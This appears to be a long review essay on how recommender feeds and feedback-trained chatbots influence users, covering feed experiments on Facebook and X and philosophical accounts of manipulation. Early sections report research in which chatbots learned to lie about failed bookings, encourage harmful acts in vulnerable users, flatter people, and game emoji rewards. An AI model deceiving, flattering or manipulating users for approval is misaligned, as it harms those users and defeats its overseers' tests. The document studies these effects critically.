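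Kasirzadeh and Evans object that Krueger and colleagues' learning methods are unlike those in current recommender research. Still, companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one with the highest engagement. If the test lasts long enough for shifts in users' preferences to affect engagement, the company can end up keeping a version that causes such shifts, even if each version predicts only the next click.

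Software can now do some of this selection. *CORAL* (2026) describes a language model that, under human supervision, repeatedly adjusts the settings of a live recommender, measures the results and uses them in its next decision. In A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen groups of users, the model raised engagement on two large social platforms. The gain could come from better matching, changes in users' preferences, or both.

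### Chat models trained on user feedback

Chatbot companies also collect signs of approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, and can use them as rewards in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training might teach a model. They repeatedly trained a chatbot on replies that other language models, playing the users, had rated up or down. The chatbot had already received safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests.

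Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to get better ratings. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence if they were likely to reward encouragement. The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible in this way, describing them in their profiles as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It also did this when the profiles did not call the users gullible.

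The test closest to user tampering involved people who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead. However, the test was set up so that these users would enjoy the harmful act and give better ratings afterwards, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. In the other tests, the chatbot mostly took advantage of users' existing weaknesses or wishes.

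Williams and colleagues found these behaviours when training on conversations of only one or two steps. With up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. A chatbot may therefore learn to deceive people without any long-term plan for changing them. Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful booking conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from making them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the changes.

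Meta has since trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji, then rewarded the chatbot for predicted hearts as well as for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active the following week. In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies.

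The same version scored 16% lower on helpfulness. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes when the user wasn't ending the conversation. Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and the system had learned to imitate endings. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. These results show that users' real reactions can make a deployed chatbot behave worse, but not that its users' preferences changed.

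OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem along with other changes. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in the A/B tests seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

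OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could well reduce flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But the toy example shows that looking further ahead can also give a system a reason to change its users. Whether the new target is safer depends on whether the system can raise long-term satisfaction by making users easier to satisfy.

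Meta's later work on its AI characters was more cautious about ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of chat models built to increase engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged. The team decided against using predictions of users' reactions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Instead, they used some of these predictions to help select training examples.

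The team's main reward came from a model of trained reviewers' preferences, which could also be misleading. In the one failed release, that model scored the new chatbot's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons based on user traffic, an unusually high figure, but the same engagement measure fell by 2.9%. Each A/B test lasted seven days, long enough to see whether people chat more but not whether months of chatting change what they want from a conversation.

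### Assumed effects and deployed systems

The main objection to the evidence on user tampering is that researchers built the crucial effect into their simulations. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, opposing posts make people more partisan by assumption, and Q-learning found a way to exploit this. They acknowledge that their model greatly simplifies polarisation and call for more realistic simulations. Their result shows that a standard method can discover and use such an effect if it exists, is strong enough and lasts.

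Small changes to the toy example show how much depends on those conditions. If each right-wing post raised the reader's click probability by 0.005 instead of 0.05, the first one would increase total clicks only if more than 60 posts followed it, so it would never be worth showing in a feed of 30. A person who uses a service for years sees far more posts than that, but the effect would also have to last. Suppose the original boost of 0.05 shrank by a fifth with each later post. The total gain would be 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.032 and so on, which never exceeds 0.25 clicks, however long the feed. That is less than the 0.3 clicks lost by showing the first right-wing post.

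A real system would also have to distinguish its own effect on users from everything else that changes their behaviour, such as elections, holidays and new jobs. The simulated recommender could train on as many identical users as it needed. Companies have more data than any laboratory, but their users differ, and they cannot rerun a user's history with different recommendations.

The techniques involved are already in use. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's work on reinforcement learning as a sign that large platforms have begun to adopt it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a language model to write advertisements, using the ads' measured performance as the reward. This doesn't establish that a deployed recommender has learned to change people's preferences to make those preferences easier to satisfy later. Sparr, who deliberately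 trained simulated recommenders to influence users, says the work isn't meant to prove that such tampering is happening now, or even that current methods make it possible.

Tampering would be difficult to detect in a company's logs, because a run of unpopular posts followed by popular ones could come from the strategy in the simulation or from a system that was only trying out different subjects before settling on the best. A better test would randomly assign people to a long-horizon system or one that predicts only the next click, and ask both groups what they want at the start and again after several months. If the groups' answers diverged, the choice of system would be the likely cause, but the researchers would still have to check whether the long-horizon system had produced the change by showing posts that drew fewer clicks at first.

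## How much do real feeds change what people think and do?

Researchers have tested the influence of real feeds by randomly assigning people to different ones and comparing what they click, feel and believe afterwards. The assignment is random because people who choose different feeds usually differ in other ways too, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The experiments below test how much influence a feed has. They don't test for user tampering, because they varied what people saw rather than how far ahead the system planned.

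### Position and displayed ratings

To measure how much a post's position matters, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's feed of popular posts. Each screenshot had ten posts, and participants had two minutes to choose one to three they wanted to read. The researchers rotated the posts through all ten positions, so different people saw the same post in different places. Moving a post from first place to between sixth and tenth lowered the odds that people would choose it by about 40%. For instance, if a quarter of people would choose a post at the top, about one in six would choose it in the lower positions.

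Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices. They judged posts to be about as relevant, trustworthy and well made in low positions as in high ones, so position affected which posts people wanted to read without changing their opinion of them. The effect could be larger in a real feed, where many people never scroll to the lower posts.

Some services also show people a prediction of how much they will like something, such as a number of stars. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments on these predictions. In two of them, people rated television programmes just after watching them. Their ratings moved towards the prediction they had seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

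*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later study by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, compared ways of displaying the predicted rating. Graphical displays biased people's ratings less than numerical ones did, but no design removed the bias completely. The bias arose partly because the prediction and the user's rating were on compatible scales, which makes it easy to adopt a predicted "4.5 stars" as one's own rating.

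Anchoring can make a bad prediction look better than it was. Suppose a system predicts 4.5 stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise have given 3.5, and after seeing the prediction the viewer gives it 4. The system records an error of half a star when the real error was a full star, and may then recommend more films of that kind. Nobody can tell from the rating whether the viewer enjoyed the film more or only reported a higher number.

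### The emotional-contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether this would change their emotions. The results, published in 2014, showed only tiny changes in the emotional words people used in their own posts, but their publication caused a long dispute about consent. According to *Experiments in Social Media* (2019), no ethics board had approved the experiment, and participants saw what looked like their normal feed. The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Hancock, consulted Cornell University's ethics board only after the experiment was over.

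The large feed experiments since then have recruited volunteers who knew they were in a study. Hancock later worked on one, a 2024 experiment on X.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 American election, Meta let outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not block the findings, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

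Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual ranked feed with a newest-first feed for some volunteers. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Volunteers who kept the usual ranking spent 73% more time on the service each day than the average American user, and those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more, so the change reduced their use by about a fifth.

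Two related experiments on Facebook reduced the visibility of particular kinds of posts. One removed reshares, which are posts that people pass on from someone else. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics further down the feed. All three experiments lasted about three months.

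| Change to the Facebook feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on what people thought or knew |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Political posts up 15%, posts from untrustworthy sources up 69%, uncivil posts down 43% | No detectable change in political attitudes or knowledge |
| No reshared posts | Political news down by more than half, posts from untrustworthy sources down 31% | Less knowledge of the news, no detectable change in attitudes |
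| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Like-minded sources down from 54% of views to 36% | No detectable change in attitudes |

The percentages in the first two rows are relative changes, some from a low base. Posts from untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of the average Facebook feed, so a 69% rise would bring them to about 4.4%. The loss of news knowledge is the only clear effect on people's minds. Andrew Guess explains that more reshared posts come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing all reshared posts left people less informed.

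The attitudes measured included affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other political side rather than disagreement with its policies. The finding of no change is fairly precise. With 23,377 participants, Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight of their main measures. A change of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to ahead of about 55% of it. Most of their estimates were much closer to zero.

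The participants also partly counteracted the reduction in posts from like-minded sources by responding at a higher rate to the ones they still saw. Posts from the other side replaced only some of the missing posts, rising from 21% to 28% of views. Posts from sources with no clear leaning rose more, from 26% to 36%.

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although they affected the group that kept the usual ranking. For part of the experiment, the chronological feed was therefore compared with an algorithm designed to limit untrustworthy news more than usual.

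Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so a good part of that gap may have been temporary. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their dates don't match exactly. It casts doubt on whether Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation, but because it mainly concerns what people saw, it isn't evidence that the ranking changed their politics.

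### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once, and the effects of those changes may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources and fewer uncivil ones. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead changed the ranking of only the posts they thought most likely to turn people against the other party. *Science* published the study in 2025.

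Participants installed a browser extension that sent their "For You" feed on X to the researchers' server before displaying it. There, a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and about one post in ten did.

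In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the study. After three days with an unaltered feed, they spent seven days in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics, so people saw 23% more hostile posts.

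The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Either effect could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Both were in the direction the researchers had predicted, and the researchers found no significant difference between the parties.

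Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 on a 100-point scale, as measured by short surveys inside the feed. Seeing more raised both by similar amounts. These changes no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment. The immediate reactions are consistent with Milli and colleagues' finding that participants felt worse about the other political side after reading tweets selected by Twitter's engagement ranking than after reading recent ones.

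Piccardi and colleagues compare their result with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison conveys the size of the effect but could mislead, because the national trend has lasted for decades, while the experiment lasted a week and measured people's feelings the next day. The participants also used X on a computer, saw at least some political content, and took part in the run-up to an election. The effect might be weaker among people whose feeds contain little politics.

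Reducing hostile posts had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted things, which may interest companies more than the other results. The rates did fall, with people liking 4.15% of posts when they saw fewer hostile ones, compared with 4.96% in the control group. A larger experiment might show that the drop is real.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

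The Facebook experiment took the algorithm away from people who already had it. X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so researchers could also test the effect of switching the algorithm on. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

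Before the experiment, about three-quarters of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Some of them had to switch to the chronological feed, and some users of the chronological feed had to switch to the algorithmic one. The researchers compared each group that switched with similar users who kept the feed they had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
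|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The figures are differences in percentage points. All the figures in the "switched on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "switched off" column are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not move people back. Too small a sample can't explain this, because the switching-off comparison had more than three times as many people as the switching-on comparison.

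Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. The opinions that did change seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People newly exposed to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists.

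Suppose a man with a chronological feed switches to the algorithm, sees a funny post from a conservative activist and follows the account. If he later switches the algorithm off, he will still see the activist's posts, because a chronological feed shows everything from the accounts he follows. Most long-term users of the algorithmic feed would already have followed accounts this way before the study began, so turning the algorithm off would change less of what they see.

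The data support parts of this explanation. After people had used the algorithm for seven weeks, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to it. People whose algorithm was switched off showed no significant change in the kinds of accounts they followed.

But the evidence on which accounts people follow is limited. Only 556 people in the switching-on comparison shared their account names, so a difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. Most of the opinion changes were also larger than that difference, so they can't all have come from people who began following a conservative account. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers instead compared two groups, one of which had originally chosen the chronological feed, and inferred that the change in opinions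 would last.

Those people were slightly older, were more often college-educated and used X more heavily. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of the asymmetry.

### Why the results differ

The length of the experiments alone doesn't explain their different results. The one-week experiment on X changed how people felt about the other party, while the three-month experiments on Facebook and the seven-week experiment on X did not.

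The choice of outcome explains more. People may form a view of a new event, such as a criminal investigation, from what they have read that month, but few change parties over a summer. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than deeper political identities. The Facebook studies mainly measured polarisation and other fairly stable attitudes, so they might have missed an effect like the one on views of Ukraine. However, Piccardi and colleagues shifted hostility to the other party by targeting hostile posts directly, so it isn't entirely fixed.

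Whether an experiment adds something to the feed or takes it away probably matters too. All three Facebook experiments took away something people had lived with for years. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts, rather than adding them, to avoid harming anyone, and they point out that adding such posts might increase polarisation more than removing them reduces it.

The platforms also differ in how much political content people see. In the X study, nearly half the posts in people's feeds were political, compared with 13.5% on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram in 2020. The researchers used different methods to identify political posts, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. The effect on opinion also depends on what a company's algorithm promotes. An algorithm that promoted both political sides equally might have no average effect, even if it affected many individuals.

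These choices change over time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook made news less visible after the election experiments. X has also rebuilt its ranking since 2023. Each result describes one feed in one period, and the company could have changed that feed during the experiment without telling anyone.

Finally, a chronological feed is an odd baseline for an algorithm because it favours whoever posts most often, since every new post goes to the top. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that a chronological feed isn't a reasonable alternative, because people like its content less and see more untrustworthy posts. Finding that two rankings lead to similar attitudes doesn't show that ranking has no influence, since a third ranking might do better or worse than both.

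### The case that effects are small

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, argue from a review of behavioural research that public debate exaggerates the problem. In their view, people wrongly believe that the average user sees a lot of false or extreme content, that algorithms are largely responsible for it, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. (Two of the five authors also worked on the Facebook experiment with like-minded sources.)

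According to Facebook's own figures, political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw in 2020. At that rate, someone who saw 267 posts a day, the average in the control group of that experiment, would have seen about 18 political ones. They would also have heard about politics from television, friends and the election campaign, so even a big change to their feed would have been a small change to everything they heard about politics.

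However, the average might barely move if ranking radicalised only a heavily exposed minority. About a fifth of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users, or more than 45 million people, got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effect in any of their 272 planned subgroup results, including those based on how much like-minded content people had seen before. This weakens the objection, though an experiment designed for the whole population may still miss an effect in a small and unusual group.

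Small effects can also matter when they reach enough people. The Facebook researchers designed their experiment to detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in likely voters' choice of candidate. It could easily have missed a one-point change, which could decide a close election. But that doesn't show there was such an effect, and nobody knows whether it would have favoured the same candidate everywhere.

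### The case that experiments understate the effects

Nearly everyone who takes part in these experiments has already used the service, often for years. If a feed influences people mainly early on, by shaping which accounts they follow and what they take for granted, an experiment that changes the feed later will show little effect. Joshua Tucker and Talia Jomini Stroud, who led the academic side of the 2020 project, listed this as one possible reason for its results, along with the short duration and people's many other sources of information.

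If this argument is right, newer users should react more strongly, since they have had less time to settle. But the effects of reducing like-minded posts on Facebook showed no sign of varying with how long people had been members. This is a weak test, though, because few people on Facebook in 2020 were new to social media altogether. An experiment on first-time users, which Nyhan and colleagues recommend, would be better.

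Other experiments have tested what happens when people stop using a service completely. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In another, during the 2020 election, it reduced reported support for Trump, though not by enough to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook lose the algorithm, but also the accounts they follow and everything else on the site, from arguments with relatives to campaign advertisements. The results could therefore mean that the influence comes from followed accounts, or that the algorithm hardly matters.

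Effects on what people post are the hardest to measure. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. A politician who finds that insults reach ten times as many readers as policy proposals has a reason to write more insults. Those insults will then appear in chronological feeds as well as ranked ones.

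An experiment that assigns individuals to different feeds can't detect an effect that ranking has on everyone by changing what people post. Suppose years of engagement ranking have made political posts so much angrier that everyone feels 5 degrees colder towards the other party. Both groups in the experiment read posts by the same angry writers, so both are 5 degrees colder and the experiment finds no difference between them. Milli and colleagues note the same limitation in the 2020 chronological-feed experiment.

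There is some evidence for the first step. Chan and colleagues describe a study by Gurjar and colleagues, who found that social media users who suddenly became popular posted more often and made their new posts resemble the ones that had brought them attention. The study doesn't establish how much angrier or less accurate posts have become overall, or how much this has changed readers' views. People who think the effects are small can fairly reply that this unmeasured influence could be tiny, and that politicians wrote insults long before feeds existed.

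An experiment to measure this effect would have to change the ranking for whole communities at once, so that writers noticed a difference in what reached their readers, and compare those communities with others that kept the old ranking. The company that runs the service could do this, but a browser extension on a thousand computers can't, because almost all of a writer's audience would still have the usual feed.

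## When does influence become manipulation?

The experiments on real feeds measured how much people changed. That doesn't settle whether anyone manipulated them, because a good argument can change someone's mind completely and a trick can have little effect. Koene and colleagues called every effect of ranking on behaviour "manipulation", but this use of the term covers all ordered lists, so it doesn't help identify the ones people should object to.

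A company can't defend its choice of what to rank first just by saying that something has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) answers a similar defence of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options, with this example. Jones is on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, and he deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse what Jones did.

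Three invented cases will help compare the main accounts of manipulation. An online shop lists kettles under the heading "Recommended for you" but puts the ones with the highest profit margin first. A lonely 15-year-old watches sad videos to the end late at night, so a video feed trained to increase viewing time shows her more of them, though nobody at the company planned this. A woman installs a health app to get fitter, and it sends her reminders to walk at the times she is most likely to go.

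### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about what affected the decision. The weakness may be one most people share, such as following the crowd, or a personal one, such as a particular fear. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open. A persuader offers reasons the person can evaluate, and a coercer leaves the person only one reasonable option.

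The shop fits this definition well. Its customers can't see the margins, and it relies on their habit of choosing from the top of a list. A list sorted by price would also favour whatever came first, but shoppers could see the order and allow for it.

The feed is covert and exploits a weakness, but the definition of manipulation also requires intention. Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist who advertised to people suspected of having depression at the times of day when they were thought to feel worst. The feed could produce much the same pattern without anyone choosing it.

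Whether the health app manipulates its user depends on how it prompts her. A plain reminder influences her openly. "Only 400 steps to go" is closer to a technique that Susser and colleagues describe at Uber, which reminded drivers trying to leave the app how near they were to an earnings goal. Susser and colleagues accept that many people see through such techniques. But if the app did steer its user covertly, it would harm her even if her health improved. In their view, the basic harm is to how a person decides, so someone secretly led into exercise is fitter but no longer understands her own behaviour. They allow that a benefit can outweigh this harm, though they expect such cases to be rare.

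The main difficulty for this account is open manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and hides neither the pressure nor its aim. An app that told its user every evening that she had let her coach down would be just as open, and many people would still call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly guilt-trip others are usually trying to hide the strategy and failing, but that is hard to believe of the nagging teenager.

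### Influence that misleads

Another approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and an exaggerated idea of subliminal advertising. The kettle buyer does think about her purchase, so the shop would not be manipulating her. If the definition expands to cover all non-rational influence, it also includes dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

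The philosopher Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account" (2025) instead treats manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a misplaced emotion or too much attention to something unimportant. It can also be a choice that goes against the person's own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. This second kind of mistake is how Noggle counts open pressure as manipulation, as when the parent buys the phone to get some peace while still thinking it a bad idea.

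On this account, the shop manipulates people because "Recommended for you" leads them to believe that it chose the kettles to suit them. The feed could cause either kind of mistake. The videos may convince the girl that everyone her age is miserable, or she may keep watching even though she believes she should be asleep. The app's reminders cause no mistake because they help its user do what she already thinks best. They would cause one if they made her fear that one missed walk could damage her heart.

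If manipulation means leading someone into a mistake, somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Some philosophers count only what the influencer regards as faulty. That standard can't apply to a recommender feed, which has no view on whether a lonely teenager's despair is justified. Others use an objective standard, but then somebody must judge how much despair the teenager's situation justifies.

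Michael Klenk focuses on negligence instead. In his view, a manipulator influences people by some method without caring whether it reveals reasons for them to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. The company behind the feed fits this description if it measures how long the girl watches and never asks whether the videos give her any reason to watch. But any company that ranks purely by engagement might also fit, even when its user is a man happily spending an evening watching videos about trains.

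### Four marks of manipulation by AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how a system could manipulate people without its designers intending it to. They identify four features that a definition of manipulation might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour can be understood as planning how the influence will serve an objective. The influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

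| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | More profit per sale | Managers chose the rule | High, unless the shop reveals its rule | A dearer or less suitable kettle |
| Feed | More viewing time | Unclear | High | Lost sleep, perhaps a lower mood |
| Health app | More completed walks | Developers chose the aim | Low, if the app explains its timing | Probably none |

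Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition, partly because each mark is hard to measure. Asking people whether a system changed them may prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, researchers must decide what would have happened otherwise. Without this feed, the girl might have watched a newest-first feed, used a rival app or phoned a friend, and she might be worse off than in some of these cases and better off than in others. Researchers also can't count every change as harmful, because a news feed that informs its readers changes their beliefs too.

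They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This makes the app with the disappointed coach coercive, which seems too strong a word for messages the user can switch off.

### Whether a trained system can intend anything

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a sad video that the system picked while trying options at random. They use the term without claiming that a system has a mind.

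Under one definition they discuss, by Hal Ashton, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The feed could have shown other videos, and it predicts, records and gains from the girl's viewing, so it arguably intends her to keep watching. If it has no measure of her mood, though, it can't foresee making her sadder, so it doesn't intend that. The definition is harder to apply to a real system, because the system's predictions may be encoded in a network that engineers can't easily interpret.

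Another method is similar to Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering and also works only in simulations. Engineers could train a second version of the feed on a simulated girl whose mood never changed. If that version showed fewer sad videos than the original, the effect on her mood was part of the original's strategy.

An incentive is usually easier to establish than intent, because engineers can look for it in the training set-up, but it is a poor substitute. A system may never learn the strategy that its reward favours, and a language model can reproduce manipulative phrases from its training text without any reward for manipulating people. An incentive to change what people believe can also be desirable, as in a program that chooses maths exercises for pupils, which schools would want for that reason. Incentives are more useful as a warning during design, while engineers can still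 change the reward.

Responsibility can also rest on what people knew. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring a system's intent from its designers, product, user or foreseeable effects. The company behind the feed may not have foreseen the sad videos at launch, but once its staff have seen the pattern in their data, leaving the system unchanged is their decision, whether or not the software can intend anything.

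### Influence that people would endorse

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, approach the problem through autonomy, which they divide into two parts. The first is acting on motives that you recognise as your own when you reflect on them. Recommenders threaten this when they lead people to act on motives they wouldn't have endorsed with enough time and attention. The second is being able to respond to good reasons for doing something else, which recommenders threaten when they bypass reflection altogether. Outside influence alone doesn't threaten autonomy, since everyone's choices depend partly on their surroundings.

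The health app does well on this test because its user wants to be fitter and would probably approve of the reminders. Bonicalzi and colleagues would still be cautious about an app that won her trust by making her feel understood, even for the sake of her health. They also distinguish a person's actual autonomy from the right to be treated as autonomous. The shop may fail to influence an experienced customer who ignores its suggestions, but it can still violate that right if it sets out to mislead.

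Relying on endorsement has a weakness, because feedback loops can also change how people see themselves. After a few months, the girl might see sadness as part of who she is and sincerely endorse her feed. Bonicalzi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with addiction, since on some theories an addict who wants to be guided by the craving counts as autonomous. The second part of their account helps here, because if the girl can't stop watching even when she has an exam in the morning, she isn't responding to reasons, however much she identifies with the videos.

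*Autonomy and online manipulation*, which criticises Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only evidence can show whether a manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. The kettle buyer is a plausible example, because she still runs her own life even though the shop misled her about one purchase.

### Which changes people would accept

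We can't decide which changes a system may cause just by asking whether a user endorses her present wants. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system needs to know people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their preferences change. They may be happy to acquire a taste through experience but not through someone else's scheme.

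The argument targets technical fixes meant to prevent unwanted preference shifts. Micah Carroll's earlier method, for example, penalises a recommender for shifts that random recommendations wouldn't have produced. Suppose the health app's user comes to love running because of the app, and random suggestions wouldn't have had that effect. The method would penalise the change, although she is delighted with it. The feed might cause an equally large change that the girl would hate. Ashton and Franklin conclude that tracing causes can't separate the two cases, so the system has to learn which changes people want.

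They suggest asking for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. A system could also tell people what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right. This would help with the feed more than with the shop, because the kettle buyer's wants have hardly changed and she lacks information about the margin.

However, a system could also shape the preferences it is supposed to respect. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might first change which preferences people want to have, and then change their preferences with their apparent consent. They expect these deeper preferences to be more stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness can change that wish too. Nobody yet knows how easily a recommender could change these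 deeper preferences.

Companies could record what people want before they start using a service, so that the system can't influence their answers. But someone who joined at 15 may have good reasons to want different things at 20, and a system that relied on her old answers would keep serving what she wanted at 15. Carroll and colleagues propose asking people both before and after. For instance, a company could ask how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. They note that a company may not want to honour a wish to spend less time on its service. It would also be wrong to serve some wishes people have about themselves, such as a teenager's wish to lose interest in food.

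### The benchmark of independent advice

In the shop's case, the question is whose interests the ranking serves. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) compares recommendations with independent advice and lists fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform away from it. Independent advice ordinarily means advice from someone who gains nothing from which option the person picks. *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) rejects an unfiltered list as the benchmark, because selecting and ordering options are part of the service.

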